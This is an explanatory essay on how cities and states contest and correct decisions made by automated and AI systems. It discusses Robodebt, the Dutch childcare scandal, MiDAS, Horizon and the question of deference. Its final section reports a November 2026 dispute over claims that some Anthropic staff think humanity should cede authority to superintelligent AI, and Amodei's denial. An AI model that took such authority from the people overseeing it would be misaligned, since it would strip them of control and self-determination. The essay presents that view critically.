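In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to disclose the source code of BOSCO, a program that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had found that BOSCO appeared to refuse people who qualified, and it asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that these concerns did not outweigh the public's interest in knowing how a program works when it affects access to a social benefit.

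The ruling suits BOSCO because its rules were coded by hand. A programmer can compare each line with the law and find a rule that excludes the wrong people. The source code of a neural network mostly shows how the software runs the model, not why the model gives a particular answer. A group that won a similar case over a city's language model would also want the instructions the city had given it, the records it could search and its test results.

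The Spanish and EU rulings are compatible because CK and Civio needed different things. CK wanted to understand one decision, and the Court of Justice held that an algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation. Civio wanted to check all the decisions and had people who could read code.

Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS, which calculates where nitrogen pollution will land, when they granted permits to livestock farms near protected natural areas. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest court in the Netherlands for most administrative cases, warned that such a program can be a black box to the people affected and put them at a disadvantage in court. The court required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and without waiting for a request.

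This is closer to what the couple need than source code, because they can check an assumption such as "the boundary comes from the 2019 land map". The following year, the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a tax dispute over a municipality's valuation of a property. Publishing the assumptions also helps people challenge wrong approvals. Environmental groups brought the AERIUS case to stop permits that the farmers who received them had no reason to contest.

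The duty is harder to fulfil when a system learned its patterns from data. A city can publish the goal, the threshold and where the training data came from, but it may be unable to list assumptions that nobody wrote down.

### Who appeals

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision don't appeal, even when their chances are good. In Western Australia, only about 6% of drivers fined by the seatbelt cameras had appealed by April 2026, although most of those appeals succeeded. In the US, the research group KFF found that when Medicare Advantage plans (government-funded private insurance for older people) refused requests for treatment in 2023, people appealed only about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals at least partly succeeded.

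A resident can have good reason not to contest a decision. Suppose a parking fine is $80, but the city halves it for anyone who pays promptly, and a driver who contests it loses the discount. Even a driver with a 60% chance of winning would expect to pay $32 by contesting, compared with $40 by paying promptly. Few people would gather photographs and fill in forms to save $8. The discount makes drivers pay quickly whether or not the fine was correct.

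Fees can greatly reduce the number of people who contest a decision. In 2013 the British government began charging workers up to £1,200 to take a claim against an employer to a tribunal. Claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed low until the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017. The share of claims that succeeded also fell, which suggests that the fees did not mainly discourage hopeless claims. These disputes were with employers, but a permit applicant who must pay to contest a city's decision also has to weigh the fee against the likely benefit.

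Appeals can also widen existing inequalities. *The Assessment Gap*, a study of US property taxes by Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard, examined appeals in Cook County, which includes Chicago. Minority homeowners were less likely to appeal their valuations and less likely to win if they did, and their reductions tended to be smaller when they won. A city that corrected only the errors people complained about could make its decisions more accurate on average while treating residents less equally.

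An opaque decision is even harder to appeal because people have to find the mistake before they can explain it. A chatbot could draft the couple's appeal for almost nothing and might suggest that they check the map. But chatbots would also make weak appeals easier to write, and a tribunal that received ten times as many cases might start using software to decide them too.

### Groups, and the burden of proof

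A group of residents can pay for evidence that none of them could afford alone. If an expert charges $20,000 to examine a parking system, no driver will hire one to fight an $80 fine, but 500 drivers with the same complaint have $40,000 at stake. A group can also reveal patterns, because 50 refused houseboat applications are much harder to dismiss as bad luck than one.

In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities sued in 2012 after the state cut the budgets for their care. The state at first refused to reveal the formula it had used, calling it a trade secret. The case became a class action for about 4,000 people, and their experts examined the formula. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. Someone who appealed alone might have had their own budget restored, but probably wouldn't have exposed the formula's flaws.

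Group actions have disadvantages too. They are slow, taking four years in Idaho and seven for BOSCO. The members need a common complaint, which may be hard to find if a black box treats every case slightly differently. They also need to know about one another, and although the city knows whom it refused, it has little reason to put them in touch.

Another way to help people who can't investigate is to make the city prove that its system works. The GDPR already does some of this by making organisations responsible for the accuracy of the personal data they use and requiring them to be able to show that they comply. South Australia's withdrawn speeding fines show how strong such a duty can be, since no driver had to prove their own speed. But the duty can also lead to valid fines being withdrawn, as most of those drivers probably were speeding.

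Caputo proposes a version of this duty for US agencies. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and the dossier would form part of the record that a court reviews. If an update effectively amended the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Caputo expects the dossier to cost less than examining each decision at length, because one evaluation can support thousands of decisions.

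Proof that a system is accurate overall doesn't show that it decided a particular case correctly. A city's permit system could be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one couple's property boundary. It seems fairer to divide the burden of proof. The city would prove that the system works and disclose the data it used, and the resident would then show what was wrong or missing in their own case. If the city couldn't produce the data, it would have to decide the case again without the system.

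### What should a judge ask?

A judge who can't understand how an AI system works could ask whether the city gave adequate reasons, whether the decision was reasonable, or whether the system has proved accurate. The same decision can pass one of these tests and fail another.

| Standard | The couple's garage, refused because of an old map | A parking garage, closed on a black-box estimate of 30% |
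| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate reasons | The city must state the distance it used, which exposes the error | The city can name its goal, data and threshold, but not say exactly why the estimate is 30% |
| Reasonableness | The refusal looks reasonable if the judge sees only the map | The closure looks reasonable if 30% is plausible for a garage of that age |
| Demonstrated accuracy | A low error rate reveals nothing about this map | The judge can ask whether about 30% of garages with this estimate proved faulty |

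In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) notes that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when they understand the reasons and can get a credible review. He argues that an accurate system can therefore still lack legitimacy, by which he means a widespread belief that it uses its power rightfully. Where it isn't feasible to explain each decision, he suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system, sending short letters explaining serious decisions, and offering a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered.

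This is good evidence about what people accept, but people can accept a wrong decision. A polite, well-written letter may persuade the couple that their garage is too close to the boundary even when it isn't. A language model can write such a letter for any outcome, so reasons protect residents only if they contain facts that someone can check.

Courts already judge many human decisions by whether they were reasonable, and often ask only whether an official's conclusion was plausible. *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes building this standard into the city's software. Residents would spend several months deliberating about what they consider reasonable, and a supervising program would check proposed actions against their conclusions, local laws and past cases. If a flood-response system's plan would send traffic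 through disadvantaged neighbourhoods, the program would flag the unequal burden and make the system revise the plan.

That could suit decisions with no correct answer. But the paper proposes the program without testing whether it would work. The program would also have to judge what is reasonable, so a resident might need to contest that judgement as well as the original decision.

Caputo would have judges defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems, a standard he calls "deference to audit". He argues that existing procedures have become a burden. The US environmental regulator's recent revision of a single limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. He also recalls Justice John Paul Stevens admitting during a technical dispute in the 1980s, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." An audit would at least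 give a judge in that position a better reason to defer than the agency's reputation.

Deferring to an audit seems most useful for deciding whether a city may use a system at all, but it would be dangerous for deciding an individual appeal. In the imaginary city, a judge who always deferred to the system would be right about 99% of its decisions but would turn away all 1,000 people it had wronged. To decide the couple's appeal, the judge needs to read the deed.

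## How is an error put right for everyone affected?

To put an error right for everyone, a city has to repair the system, find each person the fault affected, decide their cases again and compensate them for their losses. A successful appeal does none of this by itself. If the couple who were refused a garage win their appeal because a judge reads their deed, the city's map still shows the old boundaries, and the other refusals that relied on it still stand.

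Suppose the map dates from 2019 and omits every later boundary change. The city could install a new one in an afternoon, which would protect future applicants but not help the people it has already refused. Reversing the couple's refusal, correcting the map and finding the other households are separate jobs, and a city could do just one of them. South Australia's police, for example, withdrew the speeding fines that drivers had not yet paid but gave no refunds to those who had.

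### From one complaint to every case

The city first has to stop the harm from growing. It could have officials handle every application that depends on a boundary, and pause any penalties and deadlines that follow from earlier refusals. Switching off the whole system might do more harm than the fault, especially if the system also pays benefits.

Next, an engineer looks for the cause. The couple's garage is one metre from the boundary in the log but three metres in the deed, and the engineer traces the difference to the 2019 map. If the log had also shown three metres, the fault would have been somewhere else, perhaps in how the system interpreted the rule.

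The city can then look for other cases. Suppose the land registry lists 1,200 boundary changes since 2019, and 90 permit decisions relied on a distance measured from one of the old boundaries. Officials decide all 90 again. They reach the same answer in 50 cases, because the building is well clear of the boundary, and find 28 wrongful refusals and 12 wrongful approvals. The couple's strip of land used to belong to their neighbour, so the neighbour's garden is two metres narrower than the map shows. The city may therefore have let the neighbour build too close to the boundary.

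The 28 households should get their permits, and perhaps be repaid for any plans they had to redraw. The 12 are harder to put right, because some of them have already built. Many legal systems limit an authority's power to take back a favourable decision that someone has relied on, so the city would probably leave those buildings alone unless they were dangerous.

After repairing an error, the city has to check that the repair hasn't caused new ones. Suppose it replaces a faulty model with a new version and runs last year's 100,000 applications through both. The two versions disagree on 600 applications, which officials can read in about 100 hours at ten minutes each. The officials decide that the new version is right on 400 and wrong on 150, and can't agree on the other 50. Total errors fall from 1,000 to about 750, but the update would have harmed 150 applicants whom the old version treated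 correctly. The comparison also misses the roughly 600 errors that both versions make, so the city still needs to check a random sample.

| Step | Records it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Stop further harm | A list of fines, debts and deadlines still running |
| Find the cause | The data, rules and software version behind the disputed decision |
| Find the other cases | The same details for every decision, in a form that software can search |
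| Decide again | The original documents, and a current address for the applicant |
| Repay or compensate | What each person paid or lost, and when |
| Change the system and test it | Both versions, and past cases with known right answers |

### Records that someone can search

With a hand-coded system, the rules and the applicant's data are usually enough to reproduce a decision. A language model's answer also depends on the city's instructions, the documents the model retrieved, its settings and its version. Suppose a manager adds the sentence "treat unclear drawings as non-compliant" to the instructions in March and removes it in May. If the city stored the full instructions with each decision, a clerk could list every refusal made under that sentence. The clerk should then rerun each case several times with and without the sentence, because the model's answers may vary. From the refusal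 letters alone, nobody could tell which refusals the sentence had caused.

The version matters because suppliers update their models and eventually withdraw old ones. A city that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy. Otherwise, it needs a contract that guarantees access to the old version. Without either, it may have only the stored text to work from, including what an agent read and which tools it used. Caputo's proposed dossier would record the versions of each system, but the city would also have to record which version made each decision. At a megabyte of text per decision, the imaginary city would produce 100 gigabytes a year, less than many phones can hold.

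Records are useful only if people can find them. In 2019 the Dutch tax authority was behind on the deletion and archiving of old files required by privacy and archive laws, so it moved at least 64 million unsorted files into a closed store. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026) explains that staff replaced each file with a link, but a later search for a parliamentary inquiry skipped that type of link. Staff could search the store only by folder name. In late 2025 the authority confirmed that it held documents the inquiry should have received. The ministers saw no sign that anyone had deliberately ignored the store.

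Affected people need the records too. In November 2019, Dutch parents whom the authority had treated as fraudsters asked for their files, and the responsible minister promised to provide them within a month. More than six years later, an MP recalled the promise in a debate about files that parents still lacked, according to Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026).

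### New York's bus cameras

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) uses cameras on its buses to catch drivers who block bus lanes. In 2024 the scheme wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles. *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (Rose, 2025) reports that about 800 of the tickets came from what the MTA called a programming error by its supplier, Hayden AI. The other 3,000 or so went to drivers who should have received only warnings, because enforcement there was meant to begin with a 60-day warning period.

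George Han, a doctor, received about a dozen tickets even though he had parked legally. He had little success challenging them in court, but received a flurry of apologies after he went to a local television station. City staff are supposed to check every violation before issuing a ticket. The city's cameras flag more than 40,000 violations a day, according to NBC New York, and the transport department would not say how many people review them or how the reviewers missed the errors.

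The MTA cancelled the tickets and refunded the drivers who had paid. By December 2024 the supplier had also fixed the software, according to Alaniz (2024), in *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets*. These errors were fairly easy to put right because they affected two bus routes, so a clerk could search for them by route and date. Each ticket had a video, a registered vehicle and a fixed amount to repay. Fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat offenders, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12* (2026). At $50 each, the 3,800 tickets would total $190,000. They were less than a tenth of the violations the city's cameras record in a day.

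### Three failures that took years to correct

National and state agencies have made similar mistakes on a much larger scale.

| System | Early warning | Officials accepted the fault | Number affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt, Australia | December 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | About 433,000 people |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | March 2017, from a tax authority lawyer | 2019, for a first group of about 300 parents | 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025 |
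| MiDAS, Michigan | April 2015, in a federal lawsuit | December 2016 | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud |

Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It estimated what people had earned each fortnight by averaging their income from tax records, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes. For example, someone might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counted $1,000 of income for every fortnight they were on benefits, and demanded money back.

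Before the scheme began in 2015, government lawyers warned that averaging was unlawful. The agency went ahead and increased its checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. At that rate, each month of delay exposed tens of thousands more people to the same mistake.

The Australian government agreed in a 2020 settlement to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement in 2024 because a public inquiry had since uncovered evidence their side had not seen. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the administrator expects to pay fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027, and expects payments to people who want an individual assessment to start in mid-2028.

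The Sun Malaysia puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The payments above come to about A$1.3 billion, so the larger figure presumably includes uncollected debts that the government cancelled.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits and reclaimed whole years of payments, sometimes over minor errors such as a missing signature. It chose whom to check partly by using a risk-scoring model, and one of the model's inputs was whether a person had Dutch nationality. The software was only part of the failure, because officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the damage. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the authority and now the minister in charge of the recovery programme, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it.

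By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied to that programme, and those it recognised as victims had received an average of about €40,400 each, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). A quick first check had missed about 14,740 of these victims, a third of the total. They qualified only after a fuller assessment, in which officials had more information and the parents could tell their own story.

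The awards from these assessments total about €1.8 billion, but the government has budgeted €11.3 billion. It also has to pay for further losses, parents' debts, payments to children and former partners, and nearly 1,900 full-time staff. The programme has also made mistakes, including paying some parents too little interest. The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, but ANP's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that it is expected to miss that target.

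Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud. The software spread people's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with yearly income, and could treat an unanswered online questionnaire as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, a few months after claimants sued.

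Michigan later reviewed about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and decided that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part and found that 44% were wrong. By August 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after its supreme court allowed victims to sue for damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

### Why a wrong rule spreads, and why a central repair can be quick

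Suppose 20 officials share a city's permit work equally, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, one official misreads it, which affects a twentieth of the applicants. If one system handles all the applications and has the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of errors is the same, but the system has a 95% chance of making none and a 5% chance of getting every case the rule covers wrong.

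An official's mistake is easier to notice than the system's, because colleagues decide similar cases differently and an applicant might get a different answer by applying again. The system gives everyone the same wrong answer, which can look like a strict policy.

The same uniformity makes a fault easier to correct once somebody has found it. The city only has to correct the system once, and with a good log it can find the other affected cases within hours. With human officials, it has to retrain people one by one and may never learn which past cases a misunderstanding affected.

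The software was not the main reason for the delay in the three large failures. Australia, for example, could have stopped averaging incomes in any week between 2015 and 2019. Putting things right took even longer, because by then people had lost savings, jobs and homes, and no database recorded those losses.

### Quick payments and exact payments

A government can pay every victim a standard amount or work out what each one lost. The Dutch programme for the benefits scandal gives each recognised victim at least €30,000, and Eerste Kamer (2026) reports that about 60% of them received exactly that. Parents who lost more can claim the rest, but the committee that calculated actual losses had about 9,000 parents waiting and could handle about 900 a year, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from February. The government now steers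 parents towards standard amounts for different kinds of loss, which it assumes the scandal caused. Parents who insist on an individual calculation have to show that the scandal caused their losses. Many would probably get less that way, and they can't go back to the standard offer.

Even the quicker routes are too slow. A foundation that handles many of the claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to ANP's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*.

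Generous standard payments can also go to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the story, which relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments. If they are right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million, and processing them delayed help for real victims.

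In a July letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute is about the tax authority's database of the letters it sent. Some parents qualified partly because officials couldn't show that the authority had written to ask for missing information before it stopped their benefits. The recovery programme had not used the database, which government auditors have since found reliable. Palmen replied that it shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered.

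Only a full reassessment could settle who is right, and Palmen has ruled that out because it would cause delay and distress. Parents had also been promised that they could keep the money. That decision seems reasonable this late in the programme, but an early check of a few hundred randomly chosen awards would have cost little and could have shown whether the insiders' warnings were justified.

A government can reach more victims if it doesn't make them apply. New York could refund drivers from its own records. A smaller Dutch scheme also uses official records to find people whom the tax authority mistreated over other benefits, and it had paid about 4,800 of them by the end of 2025. Robodebt's victims had to register for the new settlement by May 2026. Anyone who missed that deadline gets nothing from the settlement, and that may well include people who were too ill or too wary of the government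 to contest the original debt.

### When correcting one decision changes others

Houston's school district couldn't correct one teacher's score without running the entire analysis again, because the software calculated the scores from the whole district's results. The district would have had to pay for the new analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score. The district therefore did not promptly correct scores that it knew were wrong, and the judge in the teachers' lawsuit criticised the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

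A city has the same problem whenever it ranks people for something scarce. Suppose it pays for repairs to the 100 homes in the worst condition, then finds that a home it ranked 140th should have been 60th. The home in 100th place drops to 101st, although its owner did nothing wrong and may already have hired a builder. The simplest answer is to repair 101 homes. This works if there are few errors and the city can provide a little more of what it is sharing out. It doesn't work for a single job or the last place in a school.

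One decision can also lead to another. The Dutch tax authority recovered childcare debts by withholding other benefits, such as help with rent. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a November 2026 court ruling about one such family. The authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000, some of it correctly, and took part of the mother's wages from 2017 to 2022. The court held the state liable to her three children as well, but treated the family as an exceptional case.

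To undo a sequence like that, an official has to know which later decisions relied on the first. A city could record with each decision which earlier ones it used. If a city trains its next permit model on past refusals, it also has to remove or correct the 28 wrongful ones first, or the new model may learn from them.

A correction can lead to new deductions. Under some Australian rules, compensation normally counts as income or triggers repayments, so a Robodebt victim on benefits could have lost part of the award. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* sets out changes to the law to prevent this.

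### Decisions that nobody can undo

If a city demolishes a sound building, it can pay the owner but can't give the building back. Some consequences of the benefit scandals are much worse. Australia's public inquiry linked Robodebt to several suicides. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reports that Dutch judges have removed more than 3,500 children since 2005 from parents whom the benefits scandal had pushed into financial trouble, and that only an estimated 5% have returned. One couple's two daughters came home after more than ten years in care. Nobody has established how many of the removals the scandal caused, and a state commission is not reassessing individual cases for now.

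For decisions like these, a city has to find the error before it acts. The simplest way is to wait and take reversible steps in the meantime. If the system reports that a building is about to collapse, the city can move the residents out, fence off the street and drill into the concrete to test it before deciding on demolition. This means paying rent and inconveniencing people, but money can largely make up for those losses.

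Waiting doesn't help when the delay itself can do irreversible harm, as it can with an ambulance. In such cases the city has to test the system beforehand, first by running it alongside human dispatchers without acting on its answers, and then by using it for a small share of calls. But a small trial can miss serious mistakes. If the system makes none in 60 calls, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be 5%.

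Acting in stages also limits the damage from a shared fault. Suppose a system condemns 40 buildings under the same rule, and the rule is wrong about half of them. If the city demolishes all 40 in a month, it destroys 20 sound buildings. If it first demolishes four chosen at random and has engineers examine the concrete afterwards, there is about a 95% chance that they will find at least one was sound. The city can then leave the other 36 standing until it has checked the rule. Drilling into all 40 to test the concrete before demolishing any would be better still, if the city can afford it.

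New York's warning period works on the same principle. When the MTA (2025) extended its cameras to four more bus routes, drivers got warnings by post for the first 60 days. A driver who gets a mistaken warning can report it before anyone has to pay. The MTA told Rose that it normally uses this period to find and fix glitches, but in 2024 about 3,000 drivers got fines instead of warnings.

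## Who should have the last word if the system is usually right?

In an individual case, the system's answer should usually stand unless somebody has specific evidence against it. Elected officials should decide whether the city keeps using the system, even if it makes mistakes less often than they do. People arguing about "human control" often treat these two decisions as one.

### The case for deference

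Suppose an official disagrees with one decision of the imaginary city's system, which is wrong 1% of the time. The official is experienced and has read the same file. On the earlier figures, letting officials overrule the system whenever they disagreed would leave the city with about five times as many errors, and the same logic applies to this one file. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, and an objection is L times as likely to arise against a wrong decision as against a sound one, then

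odds that this decision is wrong = L × e / (1 − e)

With e at 1%, the objection is more likely to be right than wrong only if L is above 99. The official in the earlier example, who objected to 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of sound ones, has an L of only 18. As the system improves, the same official's objections become less likely to be right, and if the system is wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, L has to exceed 999.

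Each mistaken reversal also harms somebody, and if officials can overrule the system freely, the people who benefit may be mostly those with personal connections to officials. A ban on overruling it would remove that advantage.

### Where the argument fails

The right error rate to use for an appeal is the rate among appealed decisions, because residents don't contest decisions at random. Suppose they appeal 2,000 of the year's 100,000 decisions, and those include 500 of the 1,000 errors. Among appeals, e is 25%, and L only has to exceed 3. The official who did so much damage by reviewing everything would now correct 450 errors and create 75, cutting the errors among these cases from 500 to 125. Officials might do worse in practice, because appeals probably include more of the difficult files. Still, a city has good reason to defer less to the system on appeal than in routine checks.

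The official may also know something that the system doesn't. The couple who were refused a garage have a deed that contradicts the city's map. If deeds like that turn up in one in ten wrong refusals but only one in 10,000 sound ones, L is 1,000, and the refusal is about 91% likely to be wrong even if we start from the 1% average. So an official who has merely read the same file differently has a strong reason to defer to the system, but that reason is weak if the official has a document the system never saw. A capable system could read the deed too, and the city should let it, but somebody first has to find out that the deed exists.

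All of this assumes that the city knows e. When Denver was considering the permit tool CivCheck, Robert Peek of its permitting office told councillors that results elsewhere included "99% alignment with reviewer expectations", according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026). Seattle, which he listed among the places already using such tools, had found CivCheck wrong about one time in ten. Even if the 99% figure is right, it measures agreement with reviewers. If reviewers start deferring to the tool, agreement will approach 100% however accurate the tool is, and a city that defers completely will no longer have the evidence it needs to justify deferring.

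A system can't be "usually right" about wicked problems, such as where to run a bus route, because they have no correct answer from which to calculate an error rate, so the council has to choose.

This last reply gives individual officials less freedom than it may seem to. The rule that closes a parking garage when the risk of a fault is above 20% contains a value judgement. If the council made that judgement, an inspector who thinks 20% is too cautious should ask the council to change the threshold rather than quietly reopen garages.

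### When courts presumed that a computer was right

British courts have tried a form of deference to computers, with terrible results. In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. It sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. More than 700 were convicted between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. That is over 40 a year, compared with an average of six before Horizon.

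Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended dropping the requirement. The Post Office agreed, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

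A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office held the evidence of faults and did not disclose bugs that it knew about and a subpostmaster couldn't have seen. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented former subpostmasters, argues that the Law Commission relied on the fallacy that most computer errors are either obvious to the person at the keyboard or that person's own fault.

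Horizon could have been right nearly all the time and still have produced mostly false accusations. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each submit 12 monthly accounts. The software wrongly reports a shortfall in one account in every 1,000, and another 60 accounts have money missing. The software is 99.9% accurate, but prosecutors see only the 180 accounts with reported shortfalls, and 120 of those shortfalls are false. A city that fines people based only on its system's reports has the same problem, because it acts only on the unusual results.

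Subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon was unreliable. By 2021 courts had begun to overturn the convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest.

The legal presumption that computers work correctly was still in force in January 2025, when the government asked for expert views on it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* argues for caution because the Post Office cases came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule couldn't prevent, and because making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down many trials. But it also accepts that a change could help defendants question the evidence against them.

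In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed to abolish the presumption. Courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after the minister signalled a preference for changing the rules of criminal procedure instead (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said the minister's research showed that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability, and that their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron responded to the worry about delay by arguing that if nearly every case depends on computer evidence, that is a reason to test it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

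The bill became law on 8 May 2026 without the change. A week earlier, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had discussed how to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer records, according to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). That much smaller reform would leave the presumption in place.

A sensible rule would probably treat a stored text message differently from a model's estimate that a building is dangerous. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed moving the burden of proof to the party that relies on the system and examining more complex and opaque systems more closely. Under that proposal, a city would have to produce test results and logs before asking a judge to rely on its system's answer.

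### Popper and Estlund on who should rule

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked the idea, at least as old as Plato, that those who know best should govern. He thought "Who should rule?" was the wrong question, because any answer, whether "the wise" or "the people", encourages us to give somebody unchecked power. We can't reliably pick the best rulers in advance, and even the best make mistakes. Popper therefore asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. On this view, the great merit of democracy is that people can get rid of a government without bloodshed, even if voters often choose badly. He also preferred small reforms to grand plans, since people can see what a small reform did and reverse it.

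Popper's point about mistakes still applies to an AI that a city has tested on thousands of old files before using it, because a system that passed every test can still fail when conditions or its data change. The testing does weaken his point about picking rulers in advance, and someone who favors deferring to the AI could argue that it makes the AI unlike a philosopher-king.

David Estlund's objection applies even if the expert never makes a mistake. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he grants that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He asks such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Accuracy still matters to him, and he favours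 democracy over other arrangements that everyone could accept partly because he expects it to make better decisions than chance.

Both were writing about rulers, and a permit system is not one. A building inspector has authority because a law created the post, somebody appointed them, and the city can dismiss them, not because of what they know about concrete. A council could delegate the same job to software on the same terms, and Estlund's objection would not rule this out. He rejects the step from "the system errs less than the council" to "the council may not overrule it". His objection gets stronger as the system takes over more of the council's work, for example by choosing the thresholds or drafting the ordinances that it then applies.

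Popper's test applies almost unchanged to an AI administrator. Voters can remove a mayor, but the next mayor inherits the software that makes most of the government's decisions. If the contract has four years left and nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work, that software may stay in place whoever wins the election.

Renting a model from a company adds another difficulty, because the company has already shaped the model's behaviour through training. Abiri argues that companies can adopt fair procedures, even something like a court of appeal, and still lack the public's authorisation to set the rules.

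### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about a much broader version of this question. On 25 November the US news outlet Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had repeatedly advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

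Amodei replied in a long post, much of which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, but that legitimacy and self-determination matter more even if the promise is true. He said this applies "word for word" to government by AI. His argument is close to Estlund's. He thought more autonomy for AI was often clearly desirable in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he distinguished from governing.

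Axios stood by its account. Its follow-up, republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), says people familiar with the company's discussions still describe the belief as common. It also cites a product slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports the denial alongside Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who order humans around.

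The February remark fits his distinction if he was talking about tasks. The 2024 remark is harder to fit, though it was a prediction rather than a recommendation. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. None of this establishes what Anthropic's employees believe, which is what Axios was mainly reporting.

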